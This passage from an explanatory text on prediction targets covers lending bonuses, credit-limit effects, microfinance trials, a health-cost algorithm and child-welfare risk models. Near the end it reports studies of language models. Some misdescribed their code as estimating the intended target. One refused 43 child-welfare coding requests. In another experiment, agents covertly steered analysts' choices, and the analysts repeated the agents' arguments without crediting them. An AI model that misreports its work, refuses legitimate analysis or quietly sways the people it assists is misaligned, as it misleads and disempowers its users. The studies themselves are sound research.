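| Marginal borrowers | Difference in long-run profit | Difference in default on the first loan (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants compared with native-born | +£570 (£230 to £910) | −2.5 (−25 to +20) |
| Older compared with younger | +£348 (£28 to £668) | −14.4 (−35 to +6) |
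| Women compared with men | −£10 (−£262 to +£241) | −8.3 (−32 to +15) |

Marginal immigrant borrowers were nearly four times as profitable as marginal native-born borrowers, who brought in £197 each. A simple comparison of averages would have shown a gap of only £102.

If examiners had disliked immigrants or underestimated them, marginal immigrants should have done better than other marginal borrowers on both measures. They clearly did better only on profit. Dobbie and colleagues conclude that the examiners treated the groups alike on the measure that affected their pay. But the ranges in the last column are wide, so the evidence for this is weak by itself. If marginal older borrowers did default 14 points less often, the examiners were also too strict with them, judged by early default.

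Other evidence also suggests that the bonus was responsible. Among applicants with the same predicted risk of early default, predicted long-run profit was £38 higher for immigrants than for native-born applicants, and £24 higher for older applicants than for younger ones. Simple prejudice is a less likely explanation because immigrants mostly dealt with examiners from their own background, and examiners tended to be older themselves. More experienced examiners were slightly better at avoiding default and relatively worse at picking profitable customers, as one would expect if they had learned what their bonus depended on.

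### Would a model have chosen better?

Dobbie and colleagues then trained one model to predict early default and another to predict long-run profit. They started with the people whom the most lenient fifth of examiners had approved, and whose outcomes were on record. The next fifth of examiners rejected a further 8.5% of applicants. The researchers asked what would have happened if a model had chosen the same number of extra rejections instead.

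| Who chooses the extra rejections | Change in profit per applicant | Change in default rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The stricter examiners | −£29 | −2.3 |
| The credit score that the company bought | +£9 | −0.5 |
| A model without nationality, age or gender | +£33 | −3.9 |
| A model with all the data | +£38 | −4.8 |

The two models in each of the last two rows differ only in their target, which is profit in the first column and default in the second. The examiners were much better than the credit score at avoiding defaults, but their extra rejections cost the company money, and rejecting people at random would have been more profitable.

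The study's headline figures come from a further simulation that included applicants who had been refused. It estimated that choosing by predicted long-run profit would have earned £163 (61%) more per applicant at the margin and £55 (21%) more per applicant overall. The researchers had to assume that the model predicted profit perfectly and that examiners hadn't used any unrecorded information to decide whom to refuse. Nobody can check these assumptions for refused applicants, because they have no repayment records. The figures in the table are more reliable because they use outcomes that the company recorded.

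The company never used the model. The study shows people optimising the wrong goal when their pay depended on a proxy, so it isn't direct evidence about how an automated lender behaves. However, the examiners' rejections fitted the goal of minimising early default fairly well, so a model trained on early default would probably reject many of the same profitable applicants, and do so more consistently.

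The profit measure is everything the customer paid minus everything the company lent, and it leaves out the cost of running branches and servicing loans. The records end in February 2015, so "long-run" profit covers only about two months for the last applicants in the sample. The profit gap between immigrants and native-born borrowers is too large for modest differences in cost to explain, but its exact size is uncertain.

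### Default scores and profit scores

In lending, a *default score* is a model that predicts default, and a *profit score* is a model that predicts how much money a customer will bring in. The example below uses three invented customers of a company like the British one, which loses £200 if a first loan defaults.

| | Risk of default | Profit if the first loan is repaid | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
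| Jana | 10% | £100 | £70 |
| Karim | 30% | £500 | £290 |
| Lena | 30% | £100 | £10 |

The company's profit from Karim is higher because he would top up his loan repeatedly. A profit score ranks him first, whereas a default score ranks Jana first and can't distinguish Karim from Lena, however accurate it is. If the company refuses everyone with a default risk above 20%, it loses Karim, its most profitable customer, even if it estimates his risk more accurately.

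A single cut-off on risk, like the 9.1% in an earlier section, is right only if every repaid loan earns about the same. The company breaks even on Lena at a default risk of 33%, and on Karim at 71%. It could keep its default score and set a separate cut-off for each customer, but it would then need to predict how much each would borrow later, which is most of the work of building a profit score.

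Profit scores are harder to build than default scores. The lender has to wait a year or two for the outcome, and by then its prices and customers may have changed. A few customers bring in a large share of the profit, which makes estimates noisy. The profit recorded for each customer also depends on what the lender did, because a customer who never got the chance to top up their loan couldn't have earned the lender much.

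A company could avoid the wait by using a surrogate index, described earlier, to predict the long-run outcome from short-run measures. At the British lender, early default would have been a poor surrogate because it explained little of the variation in profit and because groups with the same default risk produced different profits. Adding the number of top-ups in the first few months might help, though the study didn't test this.

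A profit score may also serve borrowers worse than a default score. Default usually harms the borrower as well as the lender, so a lender that avoids defaults spares some people debts they can't repay. But profit can come at the borrower's expense. The model ranks Karim first because he will pay £500 in interest and charges, whether the top-ups help him run his van or just keep him in debt. Dobbie and colleagues say that they couldn't estimate how the examiners' decisions affected borrowers' welfare, and that the effects of high-cost credit on borrowers are largely unknown. Their finding that the examiners were biased against immigrants therefore shows that the company missed profitable customers, but not that the immigrants it refused would have been better off with a loan at 663%.

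### Paying for volume

A different bonus can push staff towards lending too much. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied a pilot in the New England division of one of America's largest commercial banks. In 2005 the bank cut the salaries of about half its small-business loan officers by a fifth and offered them a bonus instead. Half of the bonus score depended on the amount they lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how quickly they made decisions. The other officers stayed on a fixed salary.

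The bank chose officers for the bonus according to which of two personnel computer systems held their records. It had two systems because of a merger. The assignment wasn't random, but the two groups had received similar applications and made similar decisions in 2004. The researchers used more than 30,000 applications to compare how each group changed from 2004 to 2005.

The bonus raised the number of new loans by 31% and their average size by 15%. Officers received no more applications than before, although the bank had hoped they would go out and find new customers. They approved more of the applications they already had, and lent more than the customer had asked for on 17% of approved loans in the bonus group, compared with about 3.5% in the other group.

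Defaults within a year also rose. The raw default rate was 24% higher, at 5.2% compared with 4.2%. In the researchers' main analysis, which adjusts for differences between officers, industries and months, the increase was 1.2 percentage points on a base of 4.3%, or 28%. The bank's risk managers noticed the trend, and the bank ended the pilot early in 2006.

More defaults don't necessarily mean lower profit. An earlier draft, *Do Loan Officers’ Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2013), estimated that the bonus group's loans didn't lose money on average. The riskiest loans did lose money, under reasonable assumptions about how much the bank could recover, because the bank charged hardly any more interest on them. These were five-year loans made in 2005, so a measure of default in the first year doesn't cover their performance in the 2008 financial crisis.

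The researchers' explanation of the extra defaults also changed between drafts. In 2013 they reported that officers on the bonus gave their own risk ratings twice as much weight when deciding whom to approve. In the later version, they reported that these officers relied more on outside credit scores and gave their own ratings little or no weight. In both versions, they found that the officers' ratings stopped predicting default. We can therefore be fairly confident that the bonus led to more and worse loans, but less sure how officers' judgement changed.

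The British and American lenders made opposite mistakes. Both bonuses rewarded volume, but the British one also penalised early defaults, which led examiners to refuse customers who would have been profitable. The American bonus had no such penalty, though officers would lose it if reviewers found fault with more than 5% of their approvals. Better predictions of default alone would probably not have prevented either lender's mistake.

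### Default models that stopped working

The American pilot also broke the statistical relationship between borrowers' records and default. Agarwal and Ben-David built a default model from the bank's 2004 loans and used it to predict defaults among the 2005 loans. The predictions were still informative for loans from officers on a fixed salary, but were unrelated to who defaulted when the officers were on the bonus. The borrowers' credit scores hadn't worsened, so someone who looked only at the applications would have seen no warning.

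One reason is that loan officers had previously rejected applicants whose records looked good but who had other problems, such as a weak business plan. If a new bonus led the loan officer in an earlier section to approve every applicant with almost no credit history, a model trained on her old files would still predict a 5% default rate for them, when the actual rate would be 25%.

The model still worked for loans no larger than the customer had requested, but failed for larger ones. Few loans in 2004 had been larger than the request, so the model had little data on how such loans turned out.

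Something similar happened on a much larger scale in American mortgages. Agarwal and Ben-David compare their result with a 2015 study by Rajan, Seru and Vig, which covers the years when *securitisation* spread. Lenders increasingly sold their loans to investors, who saw only certain facts about each borrower, such as a credit score. Lenders therefore had less reason to check anything else, and borrowers with a given score became riskier. Default models fitted to data from before securitisation spread predicted too few defaults afterwards.

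A lender can catch this kind of failure by comparing predictions with outcomes, as the American bank did each month. But defaults take time to appear, and when lending is rapid, the lender will make many loans before they do. It would do better to doubt the model as soon as there is a change in bonuses or in who bears the losses.

### What a higher credit limit does

When a bank decides whether to raise a customer's credit limit, it needs to know how the increase would change the customer's borrowing and risk, but a default score predicts the risk under the current limit.

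Suppose two customers each have a limit of £1,000 and a 10% risk of default. Marta pays off her card every month and would do the same with a limit of £2,000, so raising it changes nothing. Nadim always borrows up to his limit. He pays £200 a year in interest on each £1,000 if he doesn't default, and the bank loses whatever he owes if he does. With the current limit, the bank's expected profit from Nadim is

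$$0.9\times200-0.1\times1000=£80$$

If the bank doubles his limit and his risk stays at 10%, its expected profit doubles to £160. If the extra debt raises his risk to 14%, expected profit falls to £64. The bank gains from the increase only if his risk stays below 13.3%. A default score can be exactly right about both customers' current risk and still not show whether a higher limit would raise it.

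Past records can easily mislead the bank because banks give high limits to customers they consider safe, so customers with high limits default less often. A model that uses the limit as an input may then predict that raising Nadim's limit will make him less likely to default. This is the same mistake as concluding that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia.

In the American pilot, even when officers were on a fixed salary, borrowers who got more than they had asked for were 2.8 percentage points more likely to default than other borrowers with similar records. When officers could earn a bonus, the difference was 4.6 points. The larger loans may have caused some of these defaults by raising repayments. But officers chose who got the extra money, so part of the difference could reflect the kind of customer who accepted it.

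To find the effect of a credit limit, a bank could raise limits for a random group of customers and follow their borrowing and repayment for a year or more. If it already sets limits by a strict cut-off on credit scores, it can instead compare customers just above and just below the cut-off. Either way, it would have to count later defaults as well as early interest to measure profit.

### Slower repayment and larger businesses

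Lenders also influence default through the terms of a loan. Most microfinance organisations, which make small loans to poor people, require the first payment within weeks. This keeps default low, but it may discourage borrowers from making investments that are slow to earn a return. For example, a tailor who borrows 8,000 rupees and has to set aside 1,000 for the first instalments can't buy an 8,000-rupee sewing machine.

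*Does the Classic Microfinance Model Discourage Entrepreneurship Among the Poor?* (Field, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial with 845 women in Kolkata, India. They borrowed between about $90 and $225 in groups of five, though each was responsible only for her own loan. The researchers randomly chose about half the groups to start repaying after two months instead of two weeks. All the women then repaid every fortnight for 44 weeks and paid the same total interest.

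| | Effect of the two-month delay |
|---|---|
| Default | More than three times as likely |
| Starting a new business | More than twice as likely |
| Weekly business profit, nearly three years later | 41% higher |
| Monthly household income, nearly three years later | 19.5% higher |

The profit in this table is the borrowers' business profit, not the lender's. If the lender had judged the two contracts by default rate, it would have rejected the one that left borrowers with higher average incomes. Some of the women who defaulted may have lost out, which these averages wouldn't show. The delay also made the loan slightly cheaper, since borrowers kept the money longer for the same total charge.

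The lender would have had trouble offering the delay as a normal product. Field and colleagues used a simple model of its business to estimate that it could break even by letting existing customers choose between the usual contract at 17.5% interest and the delayed one at 37%. This would work only if the delay didn't tempt people to default when they could have paid. With even a modest number of such defaults, or if the delay attracted riskier new customers, no interest rate would cover the losses. So keeping the usual contract wasn't necessarily a mistake by the lender's own standards.

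### Lending to people just below the line

Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, measured how loans affect applicants whom a lender would normally have turned down. They worked with a South African company that made four-month loans at an annual rate of 200%. The median loan in the trial was $127, or 40% of the borrower's gross monthly income.

The company rejected half its new applicants. For the trial, loan officers sorted the people they were rejecting into hopeless cases and near misses. A computer then randomly selected some of the near misses for the officers to approve. The officers approved only 53% of those selected, partly because their pay gave them a reason to avoid risky loans.

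This doesn't spoil the comparison as long as the researchers compare everyone the computer marked "approve" with everyone it marked "reject". If 30% of the first group and 35% of the second went hungry at some point, the instruction to approve reduced hunger by 5 points. Since only about half the first group got loans, the effect on those who did is about $5/0.53$, or 9 points. This is the calculation used for the British examiners, with the computer's instruction in place of the lenient examiner.

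Six to twelve months later, people in the "approve" group were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to have gone hungry. They were more optimistic about their prospects but also more stressed. Karlan and Zinman report that depression got worse, but J-PAL, a poverty research centre, reports in its summary of the trial that symptoms of depression fell among men. The average effect across all the survey measures was positive, and the researchers could rule out a large negative one.

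After 15 to 27 months, people in the "approve" group were more likely to have a credit score, and their scores were no lower than those of the other group. The points borrowers gained by repaying therefore seem to have roughly offset the points they lost by defaulting, the two effects in the earlier model of delayed impact. This is some evidence against the concern that the loans trapped people in debt, although credit scores don't reflect every kind of hardship.

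The extra loans also seem to have been profitable for the company, but much less so than its ordinary loans. That suggests the officers ranked applicants in roughly the right order but set the approval threshold too high. The British examiners seem to have set the threshold too high and also ranked applicants in the wrong order. Their marginal borrowers brought in £334 each, compared with £267 for the average borrower, though that difference is within the margin of error. Lowering the threshold would have helped both companies, but the British one also needed to rank applicants by a different target.

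The two lenders' customers may not have gained equally from borrowing. The South African loans helped many people keep a job, and they cost far less than the British ones. The trial included only applicants whom loan officers considered near misses, so it can't show how loans affected people the company normally approved or those it considered hopeless. The average effect also doesn't show which near misses gained.

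## How people and language models choose the prediction target

The British lender in the previous section judged its examiners by early default because many examiners would have left before anyone knew how profitable their customers were. Practical limits like this also determine what many models predict. Passi and Barocas studied how prediction targets were chosen at a large American e-commerce company, where one of them worked as a data scientist for six months in 2017 while interviewing colleagues and taking notes.

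### From a good lead to a credit score of 500

The project they describe belonged to a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collected the details of people who wanted to buy a car on credit but had low credit scores or little credit history. It sold these details, known as *leads*, to car dealers. The project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep paying for them. The team's definition of a good lead changed several times.

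| A good lead is someone who... | What a model would predict | Why the team moved on |
|---|---|---|
| brings the dealer business | Nothing definite yet | Staff disagreed on what to measure, such as the person's salary or whether the dealer stocked the right car |
| can get finance from that dealer | Which dealer would approve each person | Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved |
| has a high credit score | The range that the person's score falls in | CarCorp had ranges for only about 10% of leads, and its suppliers used different ranges |
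| has a credit score above 500 | Above or below 500 | The model did little better than a coin toss for people near 500 |

CarCorp processed nearly two million leads in 2017, but dealers had little reason to report their decisions. American law also barred the company from getting anyone's exact credit score without consent, and people had no reason to consent because CarCorp didn't lend money.

The cut-off of 500 came from market research and word of mouth, which suggested that people above it were much more likely to get finance. The cut-off made the data easier to use, because the data scientist no longer had to reconcile one supplier's range of 376–425 with another's range of 401–450. But a range such as 476–525 included people on both sides of the cut-off, and these were the people CarCorp most needed to classify correctly. Free tax data for each postcode didn't help. The team considered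 buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but couldn't tell whether it would be useful without buying it first. Two months later, the company halted the project.

The team's switch from matching people with dealers to classification would have changed who got an offer. With matching, a buyer with a score of 480 might still reach a dealer who often lends to such people, but the classifier would have kept that buyer's details from every dealer. But a matching model also copies dealers' past decisions, including any prejudice in them, whereas a cut-off might show dealers customers they used to overlook.

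Passi and Barocas don't say which target is fairer, and they report that the staff never explicitly discussed the ethics of the choice. The choice depended much more on the available data, the cost of getting more, and what the business needed. None of the proposed targets measured whether the loan would be good for the buyer. Passi and Barocas saw similar patterns in the company's other projects, but they chose this one because its target changed so visibly. It therefore can't show how often targets change this much.

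### Sicker patients with the same score

CarCorp's team had to question its target because the model predicted it badly. A target that a model predicts well is less likely to raise doubts. A widely used American algorithm predicted how much each patient's health care would cost. Health systems used its scores to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give extra help to people with complex needs. Patients with scores in the top 3% could join directly, and others in the top 45% could join after a consultation.

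Obermeyer and colleagues audited the algorithm in 2019 and found that it predicted costs well for both Black and white patients, but that Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) attributes the gap to racism that limits Black Americans' access to care. If health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, a model that predicts costs will give the Black patients lower scores.

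Mhasawade and colleagues show that a developer who trusts the cost target can make the problem worse while trying to be fair. They used Obermeyer and colleagues' synthetic dataset, which imitates 48,784 yearly patient records. They first trained a model that didn't use race. At the same score, white patients cost more than Black patients, which looks like an error in how the model treats white patients. Adding race as an input closed this cost gap at the score where patients became eligible for a consultation, but it widened the gap in chronic conditions.

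Suppose a health system has equal numbers of white and Black patients, and spends $1,000 a year per chronic condition on white patients and $800 on Black patients. A model that sees only the number of conditions predicts $900 per condition, so every patient with four conditions gets a score of $3,600. If the model also sees race, it correctly predicts $4,000 for a white patient with four conditions and $3,200 for a Black patient with four. A Black patient then needs five conditions to get the same score as a white patient with four. The more accurate model is less fair to Black patients because it has learned that the health system spends less on them.

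A developer can look for this problem by comparing groups on a second measure. Write $h$ for the score, $A$ for the patient's group and $Y_2$ for the second measure, such as the number of chronic conditions. The developer checks whether

$$E[Y_2\mid h,A]=E[Y_2\mid h]$$

or whether patients with the same score have the same average number of conditions in each group. Suppose the second measure depends on a patient's true need and otherwise has nothing to do with race. If race told us nothing more about need once we knew the score, it couldn't tell us anything more about the second measure either. A gap in the second measure therefore reveals a gap in need. The reverse doesn't always hold, because a noisy measure can hide a real gap.

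The number of chronic conditions may not be a perfect second measure, because a condition usually enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. If Black patients see doctors less often, some of their illnesses will be missing from the record, and the true gap will be larger than the recorded one. A health system that predicted chronic conditions instead of cost would have the same problem, though probably to a lesser degree. Mhasawade and colleagues also say it is unclear how to detect a biased target when there is no unbiased measure to compare it with.

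### Families that looked low-risk because they got help

A target can also mislead when the records are accurate but past decisions changed the outcomes. Staff on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls to investigate, so they want to know how likely a child is to come to harm without an investigation. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) examined the effect of predicting the recorded outcomes instead. According to Zhang and Coston's summary, a model trained this way wrongly rates families that responded well to help as low-risk.

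Suppose that half the families of one kind would have another call made about them within six months if staff did not investigate. Investigation and support reduce this to 20%, and staff investigate 90% of these families, so the recorded rate is $0.9\times20\%+0.1\times50\%=23\%$. A second kind of family has a 30% rate whatever the staff do. A model that predicts recorded outcomes ranks the second kind as riskier, so staff who relied on it would tend not to investigate the families they could help most.

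A developer can recover the 50% in three ways. The simplest is to train only on families that staff didn't investigate. Another is to train on all families with the staff's decision as an input, then set that input to "not investigated" when making predictions. The third is to drop investigated families and weight each remaining family by one divided by its chance of not being investigated. Of 100 families of the first kind, staff don't investigate 10, and 5 of those 10 are the subject of another call. Each of the 10 gets a weight of $1/0.1=10$, so the weighted rate is $5\times10/100$, or 50%. All three require the ignorability and overlap assumptions from the section on treatment effects.

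### Do language models make this correction?

Analysts increasingly ask language models to write this kind of code. Zhang and Coston tested whether 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic would use one of the three methods. Each request described a problem, explained a dataset's columns, showed ten example rows and asked for Python code. The settings were child-welfare calls, enrolment in a care-management programme and job training, and in each the intended target was the outcome without the intervention.

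The researchers wrote seven versions of each request. The version with no hint gave the general setting and named the outcome column. Others described in plain language how the intervention affects outcomes and how staff would use the predictions. The fullest version gave the target in mathematical notation, the necessary assumption and the training procedure. Each model answered every version 30 times for each of four datasets, two of them on child welfare, giving 9,240 responses. The table shows how often the code fitted the intended target.

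| | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six older models, no hint | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Five newer models, no hint | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Older models, told how staff would use the predictions | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Newer models, told how staff would use the predictions | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| All models, full instructions | 99–100% | 100% | 99–100% |

A plain description of the decision was enough for the newer models to write suitable code, even if it didn't state the target. Without one, results varied widely between models. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 wrote suitable code in 24 of 30 child-welfare responses and its Fable 5.1 in 7, while the other three newer models did so in 3 of 90 combined.

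The figure for employment may be high partly because the models were familiar with the data. It came from a job-training study that researchers have used for decades to teach and test causal methods, so the models' training data probably included text about it. Zhang and Coston renamed the columns and slightly altered the numbers, but some responses still named the source of a dataset.

Many responses described the problem but left it in the code. Without a hint, the newer models did this in 57% of their child-welfare responses, 40% of their health-care responses and 14% of their employment responses. In 63 of these 86 child-welfare responses, the model warned that its code wouldn't estimate the risk without an investigation. A careful reader could act on that warning, but someone who only ran the code would miss it.

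The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Given a plain description of the decision, the older models claimed to estimate the intended target but included code that didn't, or misdescribed the code, in 8% of responses. The newer models did this in only 2 of 1,350. The models rarely stated their assumptions. When told to train only on people who hadn't had the intervention, the older models named an assumption behind this method in 2% of suitable responses and the newer ones in 21%.

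Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored the responses by reading them without running the code. A researcher checked 105 of the newer models' responses and agreed with Claude's assessment of the code in 104.

The low scores without a hint don't necessarily mean that the models reasoned badly. The request was to predict the outcome column, and code that did so roughly followed it. That code would even suit an agency forecasting next year's calls. In the health-care data, fewer than 1% of patients had been in the programme, so leaving them out would barely change most predictions, and the 0% and 2% scores there may have little practical importance.

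A perfect score in the health-care setting doesn't guarantee a good target either, because the code still predicts cost. Zhang and Coston acknowledge that correcting for past enrolment doesn't fix the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

### Analysts who followed their agents

An experiment by the Anthropic researchers Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin suggests that many analysts wouldn't overrule a language model's choice of target. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the researchers asked 61 analysts with experience in causal inference to judge whether a fictional advice programme for farmers worked. Fifty used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and 11 chose to work without an agent.

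The analysts had to make four choices, each between two reasonable options. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* gives the example of whether to measure productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of cost. The researchers secretly picked one option at random and told an AI agent to argue for it. The agent wasn't allowed to misrepresent the data and had to change its position if the evidence went against it.

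Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance without its influence. Given that baseline, the agent determined about 72% of the choices. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that agreement was highest, at 92%, for the choice of outcome measure.

Even analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% said where the arguments came from.

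Because both options were reasonable, an analyst who followed the agent wasn't making a mistake. The researchers also deliberately gave the agents stronger preferences than they might have in ordinary use. The agent's influence on the final recommendation was weaker. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% otherwise. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that this effect wasn't statistically significant in the main analysis.

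Three of the 50 analysts who used an agent made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 who worked alone. Those 11 had less experience on average and chose to work without an agent, so the difference may not be due to the agent.

The experiment concerned an outcome measure for judging a programme, which isn't quite the same as a target for a predictive model. The agents also argued for their options, whereas a language model may write code for the wrong target without mentioning that there was a choice. Analysts might object less to a choice they don't notice, but neither study tested this. The Insider quotes the researchers' broader concern that agents' preferences, which nobody chose, could affect important policy decisions.

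### Checking a target before training

Faster tools can also lead people to choose a poor target without any persuasion. Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) explain why the choice is hard to automate in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*. Let $Y^*$ be what the developer cares about, such as whether the pandemic harmed a student's mental health, and let $U$ be the survey answers on record. The developer builds a target $Y=g(U)$ and trains a model $f(X)$ to predict it. Software can test $f$ by comparing its predictions with $Y$, but it can't test $g$ in the same way because $Y^*$ isn't in the data.

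Guo and colleagues asked 48 students, all with some training in machine learning, to choose targets for mental health and for academic performance. Each target was one survey answer or two joined by "or", such as "worried about mental health or angry while attending classes". This gave 55 candidates for each task. The software trained a model on any candidate straight away and showed the model's *sensitivity*, the share of positive cases it caught.

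Each student worked with two of four versions of the software. The first made no recommendations, the second ranked targets by sensitivity, the third ranked them by relevance, and the fourth recommended targets that no other candidate beat on both measures. The software estimated relevance by comparing each target's wording with the goal's.

Students who saw no relevance scores chose targets that were easier to predict but less relevant, by more than one standard deviation. The researchers found the same pattern when they judged relevance by the students' own comparisons of targets instead of the software's score. Students described their final choices as "moderately relevant" whichever version of the software they used, so those without scores don't seem to have noticed that their targets were less relevant. Those who started without recommendations tended to try relevant targets first and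 then move towards ones with higher sensitivity.

Sensitivity is also easy to raise without better prediction. Joining two answers with "or" makes more students count as positive, and a model that labels everyone positive catches every case. The students might have been less tempted to combine answers this way if they had used a fuller measure of accuracy.

Showing relevance scores seems an easy way to reduce this bias, but a score based on wording might well rate "health-care cost" as a good match for "health-care need". Guo and colleagues acknowledge that such scores can miss causal relationships. They also caution that experts, who know their subject better than students do, may be less influenced by scores of either kind.

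Zhang and Coston propose a more formal check. Before asking a language model for code, an analyst should write down:

- the target, including the decision it assumes, such as the risk of another call if staff don't investigate
- which columns record the outcome, the past decision and the facts known before that decision
- which past cases to train on
- the assumptions that let those cases stand in for everyone else

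The analyst should then read the code to see which columns and records it uses, because the model's explanation may be wrong. In the experiments, full instructions almost always led to suitable code. Nobody has yet tested whether analysts who follow this advice in their daily work build better models.

These checks catch different mistakes. CarCorp's staff could have answered every question on Zhang and Coston's list and still chosen a cut-off of 500. A comparison with a second measure, such as the approvals that a few dealers reported, might have shown how many people below 500 could get finance. The health-cost algorithm needed the same kind of comparison, broken down by race.

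### Should a model decide at all?

Wang and colleagues call for more than better targets. They argue that systems that make decisions about people by predicting their future share so many faults that developers should have to justify using one at all. They don't consider good accuracy on test data enough justification.

One reply is that if a model doesn't make the decision, a person has to, and people also pursue poor targets. Dobbie and colleagues estimated that a model trained on long-run profit would have done better than the British loan examiners, who were working towards their bonuses. A simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues suggests that a forecast could also improve the choice of patients for joint replacement.

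These examples are a stronger argument against refusing such systems altogether than against making developers justify them. Neither model had a field trial, and the lender's gain was in profit, which may have come at its customers' expense. A developer could meet Wang and colleagues' demand by giving the tool to a random group of staff and comparing what happens to the people they serve with what happens to those served by other staff.

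This is harder in child welfare. An agency can randomise which staff see a risk score, but it can't directly observe harm to children. It can count later calls, but these depend partly on who reports a family, so a trial might show that a tool reduced calls without showing that children were safer. Zhang and Coston also point to concerns about surveillance and the agencies' power, which a better target doesn't resolve. One OpenAI model in their study refused 43 child-welfare requests. Zhang and Coston advise analysts to take concerns seriously when they appear in a model's responses, but not to rely on them appearing there.

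Sometimes the target fits the goal, but people object to the goal. Passi and Barocas describe American colleges that estimate how much a discount would change each applicant's chance of enrolling. A college can take the $20,000 that would give one poor student a full scholarship, offer $5,000 each to four richer students who would otherwise go elsewhere, and earn $240,000 from them over four years. This college is targeting by effect, and may estimate the effects well. Someone who thinks aid should go to students who can't afford college would have to change the college's goal.
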